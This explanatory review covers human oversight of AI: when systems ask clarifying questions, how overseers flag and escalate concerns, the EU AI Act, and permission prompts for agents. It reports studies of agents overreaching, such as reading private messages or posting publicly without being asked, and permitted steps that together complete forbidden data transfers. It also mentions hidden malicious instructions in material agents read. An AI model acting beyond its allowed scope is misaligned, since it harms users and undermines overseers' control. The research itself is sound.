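The *value of asking* also depends on whether the answer could change the decision. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the system's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its options. Even an answer that changes its beliefs can be worthless. For example, if the system is 70% sure it should decline, and the possible answers would make it 60% or 80% sure, it will decline either way.

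Many systems ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold, regardless of the stakes. With a threshold of 80%, a system that is 70% confident asks even if an error would waste only 10 minutes and the answer would take 5 minutes to get but save only 2. Under the same rule, a system that is 88% confident doesn't ask, even if an error would waste 1,000 minutes and the answer would save 20.

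In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language models apply the decision rule themselves. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, drafts a few questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and predicts how likely each answer is. It then estimates how much better its best action would be after each answer. From each question's expected gain, it subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net gain, or acts if no question has a positive one. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, on tasks including medical diagnosis and online shopping.

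The method depends on the model's own probabilities. If a model wrongly puts its chance of error at 0.01, then in the loan example it will calculate that no answer could save more than one minute, and it will make the error without asking.

### Prediction sets in KnowNo

KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model, checks the model's confidence against past cases. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo handles the instruction in four steps:

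1. The language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. The options that remain are the prediction set.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from *N* calibration cases for which people have recorded the right option. Each case gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. For an acceptable failure rate ε, the program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the one in position *k*:

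*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

If that score is *q*, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

With 19 calibration cases and ε = 0.15, *k* is 17. Suppose the 17th score is 0.75, which makes the threshold 0.25. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both exceed the threshold, so the robot asks. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.12, only the plastic bowl does, so the robot uses it without asking.

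The method guarantees that the prediction set contains the right option with a probability of at least 1 − ε, provided the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the 19 calibration scores, so it lands in the lowest 17 at least 85% of the time. The 85% is an average over possible calibration sets. In their experiments, Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases and a stricter threshold, so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

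The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model produces larger prediction sets, so the system asks for help more often. In kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, the robot's plans were right 87% of the time with Google's PaLM 2, and it asked for help in 67% of cases. Without help, PaLM 2's plans were right 62% of the time. With the weaker GPT-3.5, tested without the physical robot, plans were also right 87% of the time, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases. Later robot planners such as *CoFineLLM* (2025) use the same procedure to build their prediction sets.

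If a bank using this method calibrated the threshold during a boom, the guarantee might fail in a recession, when applicants no longer resemble the calibration cases. The guarantee also assumes that the bank officer always chooses correctly. If the system asks her in 67% of cases and she picks the wrong option in a tenth of them, her mistakes could add almost seven percentage points to the failure rate.

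The guarantee also holds only on average. With ε = 0.15, the right option may be missing in up to 15% of cases, and these may be the cases where the model was confident in a single wrong option and so did not ask. Finally, every error counts equally toward ε, whether it is putting a metal bowl in the microwave or an apple in the wrong drawer. A designer who cares about the difference has to return to comparing the consequences of asking and not asking.

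### Why language models guess

In most chat assistants, the language model decides whether to ask, and it seldom does. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. They built a benchmark, VagueBench, by taking complete queries and removing either the goal or both the goal and some of the details. When both were missing, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. All three developers have since released newer models.

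A low rate of asking can be acceptable in a chat, where correcting a wrong guess may be less trouble for the user than answering a question. Guessing is riskier when an agent is about to act.

Training helps explain the habit of guessing instead of asking, because much of it scores one reply at a time. Suppose a reply earns 1 point if it contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. A guess that is right 40% of the time earns 0.4 on average, while a question earns 0, so training favours the guess. Suppose instead that the developer waits for the user's reply, scores the final answer and deducts 0.1 for the question. If the final answer is right 90% of the time, asking earns 0.8 on average. Guessing still earns more when a guess would be right 95% of the time, so the model can also learn when not to ask.

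*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) reports that training worked better with preferences judged after the user replied to the model's response than with standard preferences, which are judged on the response alone. *SpeakRL* (2025) and *When and What to Ask* (2026) use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for asking good questions.

A developer can also just tell the model to ask. Zhang, Bao and colleagues compared this with two kinds of training, using the open model Qwen3.5-27B. The table shows how often each version asked a question.

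| Version | Goal missing | Goal and details missing | Nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompted to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to imitate the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Trained with DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The researchers conclude from the second row that the original model could already elicit information. But the prompted model asked about as often when nothing was missing, so this result shows that it could ask questions but not that it could recognize when to ask them.

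Their own method, DialogGRPO, teaches the model to tell the difference. At each point in a training conversation, a stronger model that knows the missing facts proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. Each question gets a score for the facts it uncovers and for how well the conversation can end from there. Training then favours the questions that scored higher than the others proposed at that point. However, the simulated user always cooperates. The skill also transferred only in part. On ambiguous questions from another data set, AmbigQA, the trained Qwen model asked 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%.

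Researchers disagree on whether models fail to notice gaps or notice them and answer anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question when told to classify it, but rarely ask for clarification when told to answer it. They asked even less often when given retrieved documents, whether or not the question was ambiguous. However, *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models struggled to distinguish complete programming instructions from incomplete ones. The findings may differ because gaps are harder to notice in a long technical task than in a one-line question.

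### Asking for the facts that matter

An agent also has to ask for the right fact and then use the reply, which seems to be the easier part. In *Ambig-SWE*, interaction improved performance on incomplete tasks by up to 74% compared with no interaction.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on database and software tasks that they couldn't complete without further information. The models solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 64–88% of the software tasks within three attempts when they had all the information at the start. When they had to decide when to ask a person for it, the best model solved 38% of the database tasks and 12% of the software tasks. On the software tasks, models often replaced the missing information with confident guesses, based on common practice, that were wrong for the task.

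Benchmarks can also measure whether agents ask about the facts that affect a decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which an operator knows facts that are missing from the records. A solver calculates whether each fact changes the best plan. In one task, a vehicle's 10:00 deadline changes the plan, but a similar deadline for a second vehicle does not. In a task about blending candy, a new price for glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best blend the same, so the agent doesn't need to ask about it.

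The agents submitted a first plan and could revise it twice if the operator rejected it. A plan's loss runs from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that can't be carried out.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan can't be carried out | Last plan can't be carried out | Loss of first plan | Loss when given all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
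| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The models were much better at planning than at finding out what they needed to know. The three that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32–41% of the similar facts that didn't. This slight preference for facts that changed the plan disappeared on most of the largest tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task on those but learned only 37% of the facts that changed the plan.

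The rules made asking harder than it might be in practice. The operator answered only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" revealed nothing, though a real dispatcher might well give a useful answer.

In other respects, real people are less helpful than the simulated users in most benchmarks. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator. When replying to a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. The researchers therefore tuned the simulated operator used for the table to reply more like people. This change raised some scores and lowered others, but with either operator, agents did far worse when they had to ask for the facts.

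### Needless, leading and unanswerable questions

Asking more questions often adds little. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and scored 5.5 points higher than without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9 points.

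Two annotators also compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. They usually found the conversation with more avoidable questions more tiring, and question length made little difference. A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer.

Limiting the number of questions reduces the burden on users, but it also loses some of the benefit of asking. A limit of one question reduced the burden by 73%, and agents kept 49% of the score they had gained by asking. With a limit of two, the burden fell by 52% and agents kept 71% of the gain. With a limit of three, it fell by 36% and they kept 80%. Agents kept 86–94% of their total score under these limits. A more selective method checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers. It removed 20% of the least valuable questions and only 5%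 of the most valuable ones.

The same researchers found that a version of the value-of-information rule did not reduce the burden on users. Under the same limits, three GPT models also chose less valuable questions with the rule than without it. But this version estimated how much an answer would reveal about the user's needs rather than how much it would improve the outcome, so the result doesn't show how well the full rule works.

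Leading questions can do more damage than needless ones. In the loan example, the officer knew about the leave in 20 of 100 cases, and asking her cut the errors from 30 to 10. Suppose the system instead asks "She was on leave, wasn't she?" and the officer agrees in a quarter of the 80 cases where she doesn't know. The system then wrongly approves most of those applicants, raising the errors from 10 to 25. The answer now saves 5 minutes on average, the same amount of time the question takes. "Do you know why her income fell?" doesn't suggest an answer. Methods that rely on fixed answers should at least offer "I don't know" and "none of these".

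An overseer may also be unable to answer. A manager who asks an agent for a sales report probably doesn't know which database table holds the corrected figures. *Asking What Matters* (2026) treats this as a separate problem in software tasks, studying both which missing information affects success and which questions users can answer. A question that only a specialist can answer should go to the specialist, because an overseer who feels obliged to reply may guess, and the system may treat her guess as fact.

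### How answering questions affects the overseer's checking

All of these benchmarks measure the system's success at a task, not whether the overseer becomes better at judging its output. One experiment suggests that answering the system's questions makes her check its output less. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment, each with three firm requirements. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and adapted its answer to their replies. Everyone saw one correct answer and two that each broke a requirement, such as a two-week wait for a lock that had to be installed within a week.

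| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted an answer with an error unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Participants who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, though they reported no more trust. They accepted more answers of both kinds but were hardly better at telling them apart. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them.

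Participants accepted 60% of answers with an error in something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% of answers with an error in something it hadn't asked about. They may have taken the question as a sign that the assistant had dealt with that topic, although it had asked only about a preference, not the requirement.

The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a more personal answer. When the assistant asked no questions, it picked preferences at random, so participants had more reasons to request changes and perhaps to read closely. A third group could get answers matched to preferences they had stated on an earlier form, with no questions from the assistant.

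If the acceptance rates in the table held for the loan officer, a question would have to prevent more errors to be worth asking. A question that cuts the system's error rate from 30% to 10% lowers the share of cases in which she accepts an error from 11.7% to 5.2%. If an error takes up 100 minutes only when she accepts it, the question saves 6.5 minutes instead of 20, barely more than the 5 it takes. A question that cuts the error rate from 12% to 10% raises the share from 4.7% to 5.2%. At these rates, a question has to remove more than a quarter of the system's errors to reduce the number she accepts.

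Studies that measure only satisfaction would miss this effect. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), for example, asked people how helpful and relevant they found a health assistant that asks questions, and whether they preferred it to an ordinary one.

Questions that make people examine the system's suggestion may work differently from those that collect information. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who received reflective questions became more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow incorrect ones than earlier in the experiment. A system could use both, asking for the missing fact before it answers and then asking the overseer to check the answer against a particular requirement. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest starting these checks with the requirements closest to what the system has just asked about.

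## Flagging and escalating a concern

A clarifying question helps only when the system detects that something is missing, and the answer affects only the case at hand. With a flag, the overseer raises a concern herself and sends it to someone else. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an overseer who notices a risk she can't deal with and flags it to people who can, such as the system's developers. Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority or different powers.

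### What a flag adds to a rejection

Unlike a rejection, a flag can record a doubt without deciding the case. Suppose the loan officer thinks there is a 30% chance that a recommendation is wrong. If she can only accept or reject it, she should accept it. Over ten such cases, accepting every recommendation leaves about three errors, while rejecting every one creates about seven. Neither choice records her doubt, which is useful because errors are unusually common in these cases. If she flags all ten, someone with more time or better information can look for the three errors.

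A flag can also report a fault that affects many cases. If the bank handles 10,000 applications a year and one applicant in 500 is returning from parental leave, the model may misjudge 20 people a year for the same reason. The officer helps only one of them by refusing one recommendation. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes overwriting a bad output from triggering intervention by developers who can adapt the system. The officer may want to do both, or she may accept a recommendation that happens to be right and still report the faulty reasoning behind it.

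### The path of one flag

Suppose the officer flags the recommendation to decline the applicant who was on leave. Her entry has three parts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of concern | Missing context, may affect other applicants |
| Evidence | Applicant said by phone that she was on parental leave last year and has returned to a salary of €40,000; payslip requested |
| Urgency | Bank must reply to the applicant by Friday |

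The type of concern determines who should receive the flag and lets the bank count similar ones. If four branches each report one case as free text, the bank may treat them as unrelated. A reviewer who isn't given the evidence sees only a file in which income fell by half, and a flag that doesn't state its urgency may wait in a queue until after Friday. The form also has to be short. Gaube and colleagues list effort among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible, and they warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly.

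This flag needs two recipients because a senior credit officer can decide the application but can't change the model, while the model team can change the model but can't decide the application. If the flag goes only to the model team, the applicant may be refused while the team investigates. A shared inbox is also risky because each reader may assume another will deal with the flag. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found this risk of diffused responsibility between two designated overseers by writing down the roles.

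The bank should hold the decision while the flag is open. Otherwise the refusal letter may go out before anyone reads the concern. But some decisions can't wait. A clinician who doubts an AI system's reading of a head scan for acute bleeding has to act at once and report the problem afterwards.

Next, the senior credit officer reviews the application with the new evidence. Without this review, the bank must either ignore the flag or let one person's doubt overturn the recommendation.

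The officer then gets a reply with the outcome and the reason for it. The reply is easy to leave out because the case is already closed, but without it she can't learn which of her concerns were justified. Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes as one thing that helps overseers interpret warning signs. An officer who never hears back may also conclude that flagging is a waste of time.

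Finally, the model team looks for other applicants with the same problem, corrects how the model treats leave, and tests the corrected model on old cases. If nobody does this, officers have to catch the same fault repeatedly, and some applicants will get an officer who doesn't know about their leave.

Repair can take months, so an organisation may need to limit the system's use in the meantime. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a radiologist overrides an inaccurate output and changes the report for one patient. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns across cases, and a governance committee limits the system to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports the problem to the vendor.

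### How readily should an overseer flag?

An overseer who flags at the slightest doubt catches more errors but gives reviewers more work. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to separate two reasons why overseers differ. One is sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The other is response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the evidence they perceive.

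Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and an overseer flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. She raises 30 true flags and 95 false ones, and misses 20 errors. Only 24% of her flags are true, mainly because correct outputs are much more common.

To predict what happens if she becomes stricter, the usual model assumes that each output gives her some degree of suspicion, and that she flags those above a threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for right outputs and another, higher on average, for wrong ones. If the curves have the same spread, the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

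*d′* = *z*(share of wrong outputs flagged) − *z*(share of right outputs flagged)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Here *d′* is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53. Moving the threshold changes both shares but leaves *d′* the same. The table assumes that a reviewer needs ten minutes per flag.

| Threshold | True flags | False flags | Errors missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
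| Lenient (flags 20% of right outputs) | 38 | 190 | 12 | 38 hours |
| Original (10%) | 30 | 95 | 20 | 21 hours |
| Strict (2%) | 15 | 19 | 35 | 6 hours |

The strict threshold saves the bank about 15 hours of review but misses 15 more errors, or about one for each hour saved. The lenient threshold catches eight more errors than the original but takes about 17 more hours, or just over two hours per extra error caught. The best threshold depends on how much harm an error does. An organisation that simply tells overseers to raise fewer false alarms will also miss more errors.

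Better evidence can improve the trade-off itself. If an interface raised *d′* to 2, an overseer who still flagged 10% of correct outputs would catch 38 errors in 22 hours of review, whereas the lenient threshold took 38 hours to catch as many.

The share of flags that are true also falls as the system improves. If 10 outputs in 1,000 were wrong and the original rates still held, the overseer would raise six true flags and 99 false ones. A manager who saw only this record might think the overseer had become careless, although her judgement hadn't changed.

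Counting true and false flags also requires agreement on what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues point out that this is harder for unfairness, because someone has to choose a standard first. Suppose a model approves the same share of men and women among those who would repay, but a smaller share of women overall. A flag for unfairness is false if the standard compares only applicants who would repay, but true if it compares all applicants. The form should therefore ask what the overseer thinks is unfair, and the bank should choose the standard before it judges her flags.

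### What the second reviewer needs

How the bank handles flags can matter more than how many it gets. If each case has only two possible answers, the 125 flags from the original threshold can lead to very different results.

| What happens to flagged outputs | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 950 |
| The bank reverses every one | 885 |
| A second person judges each case afresh, without the overseer's evidence | 936 |
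| An informed reviewer upholds 24 true flags and 10 false ones | 964 |

The third row uses rates from Berger and colleagues' hybrid confirmation tree, in which tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer in 47% of disagreements where it was wrong and 29% where it was right. At those rates, reviewing these flags would correct 14 errors and overturn 28 right answers. The rates come from other tasks and a less accurate AI, so 936 is only an illustration. Still, it shows that a second opinion can make a highly accurate system worse if the reviewer is no better informed than the first person.

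The last row assumes a much more selective reviewer. To get close to that selectivity, the bank would have to give reviewers something extra, such as the overseer's evidence, more time or more expertise.

### Overrides at a child-welfare hotline

No experiment seems to have compared the accuracy of final decisions between overseers who can flag outputs and overseers who can't. There also seem to be no good figures on how often professionals use the reporting functions in their AI tools. The effect of flags on accuracy is therefore unknown, and the best field evidence is about overrides.

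In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of later harm, such as a child's removal from home. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

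The county later found that a fault had fed the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real counts from a family's records. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the displayed ones and with workers' decisions up to December 2017.

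The workers' decisions followed the recalculated scores more closely than the scores on their screens. Among cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, workers sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated, compared with around 30% of the others. The outcomes supported these choices, as more than half of the investigated cases with understated risk led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

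Workers found it harder to override scores that overstated risk. They still investigated 57% of the cases labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases with that label. This suggests they were more willing to depart from a mistaken label, even though doing so needed approval. Outside the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear evidence that workers corrected for overstated risk.

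The study doesn't show that workers knew the scores were wrong, because they could have disagreed with a faulty score just by forming their own view of the case. They could still hear the call and open the county's records, which held the correct history even when the tool received zeros, and they had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. The result is good evidence for letting overseers keep the original information and the freedom to depart from the output. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the open question of whether people trained only with the tool would do as well.

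The study also illustrates why case-by-case correction may not be enough. The tool showed only a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if they had also seen the inputs. A worker who saw "0 previous referrals" listed for a family with a long history could have reported the error, and one report might have led to a fix for every later case. The researchers also consider that workers might instead have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped checking the records.

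The supervisor's approval is a form of second opinion, but workers needed it only to drop a high-scoring case, not to investigate a low-scoring one. This makes sense if missing a child in danger is worse than an unnecessary investigation, though investigations can also harm families. The county had no comparison group without the approval rule, so the study can't show whether supervisors improved the decisions.

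A proper test of flags would need to check outputs that nobody flagged. In the example of 1,000 outputs, reviewers can find the 30 true flags by checking all 125. The 20 missed errors are scattered among the other 875 outputs, and a random check of 100 of those would turn up only two or three. Without a larger check, an organisation can't tell whether an overseer misses few errors or many.

### What overseers asked for

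Faas and colleagues report that two of the four groups in their 2025 grading workshops chose not to include an accept-or-reject decision for each student test in their designs, and kept only a button to finish the task. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. This is close to flagging, because an overseer could mark a doubtful grade and move on without working out the right one.

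All four groups wanted to sort or filter the tests to focus on the important ones, such as those with unusual answers or with zero or full marks. Some wanted to start where the AI was least confident. Starting there could raise the number of true flags per hour, but errors the AI made with high confidence would get less attention.

One group designed a "Board of Shame" where overseers could share odd or funny student answers with each other, and a participant said it would make them bookmark every strange case. Such a board might show that several people had met the same problem. For it to work as a flagging system, someone who could change the grading would also have to see the posts. Participants were unsure what they were responsible for, and a flag form could help by naming the person who takes over the case.

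### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use it. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, high-risk systems must have suitable interface tools for human oversight. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee them must be able to:

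- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it so as to detect and address anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The article doesn't mention a flag function. A provider could meet the fourth requirement with a reject button, but overseers can address an anomaly they can't fix themselves only if they have a way to report it.

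For remote biometric identification systems only, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system and keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend its use. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.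 Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance can fulfil the monitoring duty by following those rules.

These duties fall on the organisation, but an overseer is often the first person to see the problem. If nobody reads her flag, the bank may not realise it has something to report. Article 26 doesn't prescribe an internal route for flags or require a reply to the person who raised one.

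None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets the following dates for both articles:

| High-risk systems | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered through the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

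### An applicant's challenge

The loan applicant may also object to the decision, but for a different purpose. The officer flags a concern as part of her job, and the bank can reasonably handle urgent flags first or combine several into one investigation. The applicant wants a new decision on her own case. If she has a right to contest the original decision, the bank can't just note the problem for the next version of the model.

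Each can also reveal errors the other would miss. The applicant knows about her leave even if no officer phoned her. But she sees only her own case, so she can't tell whether the model treats everyone returning from leave this way. People also have little reason to challenge mistakes in their favour, so applicants' complaints will reveal wrongful refusals far more often than loans the bank should not have made.

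An applicant can't challenge the system's part in a decision if she doesn't know about it. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists in decisions about them, with separate rules for law enforcement. The article doesn't give them a way to contest the result, so that must come from other law or the bank's own procedures. If the bank relied only on its officers' flags, the applicant would have no remedy when the officer saw nothing wrong.

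## Questioning, correcting and interrupting agents at work

A flag can wait in a queue for days, but an agent may take its next action within seconds. Suppose the loan officer asks an agent to prepare 40 applications for an outside home appraisal firm and tells it that applicants' salaries must not leave the bank. The agent opens the files, builds a spreadsheet, checks addresses and writes to applicants whose papers are incomplete. The officer has to judge a sequence of actions, many of which the agent took while she was doing something else.

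Steps that each look acceptable can together cause harm. The agent may copy whole files into the spreadsheet, which does no damage while the spreadsheet stays inside the bank. An hour later, it may ask to send the spreadsheet to the valuer, whom the officer has approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative authorization failure. Whether the last step is acceptable depends on an earlier step and the original instruction, so a prompt that shows only the last step leaves out what the officer needs to know.

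Small risks also add up. If one action in 100 is harmful and the agent takes 50 independent actions, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 40%. An overseer who stops 60% of harmful actions would still let at least one through in about 18% of such tasks.

An agent's design partly determines how much its overseer has to judge. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy, which need not rise with its capability. The paper defines five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. A bank could therefore use a very capable agent and still make it stop before it sends anything.

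For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They wanted efficient oversight more than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

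### Editing the plan

If an agent writes out its plan before acting, the overseer can correct a mistake before it has consequences. The loan officer might change "export the applicants' files" to "export addresses and property details only".

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with agents as everyday assistants, found that user involvement can help or hurt. When the agent's first plan was good, users who took part in planning could make it worse. Involvement while the agent carried out the plan was more useful, and led to the best execution accuracy on most tasks once the researchers accounted for plan quality. Neither kind of involvement significantly improved how well users' trust matched the agent's performance.

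Like refusals, an overseer's edits can do more harm than good when most plans are already sound. An interface could reduce this risk by asking the overseer only about conditions the agent has no information on, much as a hospital might ask a surgeon to adjust a forecast instead of making one from scratch.

A good plan can still go wrong, and an early error can spread through later steps and force a restart, so some designs add checkpoints. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. This preference doesn't show that people catch more errors at checkpoints.

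### Why people stop reading permission prompts

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. By default, it asks for approval before it writes to any file or runs any command on the command line, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This is another approve-or-reject interface, but the person may face it dozens of times in an afternoon.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Only 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

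One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the point of being faster. Another had stopped caring once the approval requests became familiar, and a third often approved without much thought when rushing to finish something. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that treats repeated approval as a stable preference and starts approving similar actions automatically, since the user may only have been tired.

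Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, heard similar reasons from 12 regular users of generative AI. They checked less when little was at stake, when time was short, or when the system had been right several times in a row. Some did this deliberately, which can be sensible for unimportant work. Others realised only afterwards that they had checked less, including one who found that an article the AI had cited did not exist.

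A user who approves most requests may still be reviewing them carefully. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code. At that rate, a user refuses 70 of every 1,000 requests. If 10 of the 1,000 are harmful, those refusals could include all 10, or fewer than one on average if the user refuses at random.

People do pay more attention to some requests. In the survey, 77% said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and nearly everyone was more willing to allow actions that only read data. This suggests that agents should ask less often about harmless actions. In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier checks whether each action might be destructive before it runs, so the user gets fewer prompts. The software developer Simon Willison thinks this is better than constantly asking for approval, but he still worries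 about accidental damage and about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

### Rules written in advance

An overseer can also decide once for a whole type of action, for example by forbidding an agent to delete anything. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people in the US who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the user's requests and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

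One group decided on every action. Another decided on ten actions that a model had picked out, including all seven cases of overreach. A third, the policy group, began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| | Decides on every action | Model picks out actions | Writes own rules |
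|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the policy group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on everything (95% interval 8 to 32). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The groups without rules let 94% and 97% of the necessary actions go ahead, and the policy group's rate was also high.

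The rules protected people poorly because most of them left each decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in the policy group, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

People who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see its prompts, so the approval rates in the table compare somewhat different people. This can't explain why the policy group blocked less overall, because that count includes everything its "never" rules stopped. Yan's experiment doesn't identify the cause, but writing rules may have made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk. In an earlier experiment, people similarly accepted more errors on topics the assistant had asked them about.

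Approving overreach is not always a mistake either. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, and users might welcome some of these actions. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Without that action, the approval rates for prompts are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the pattern remains.

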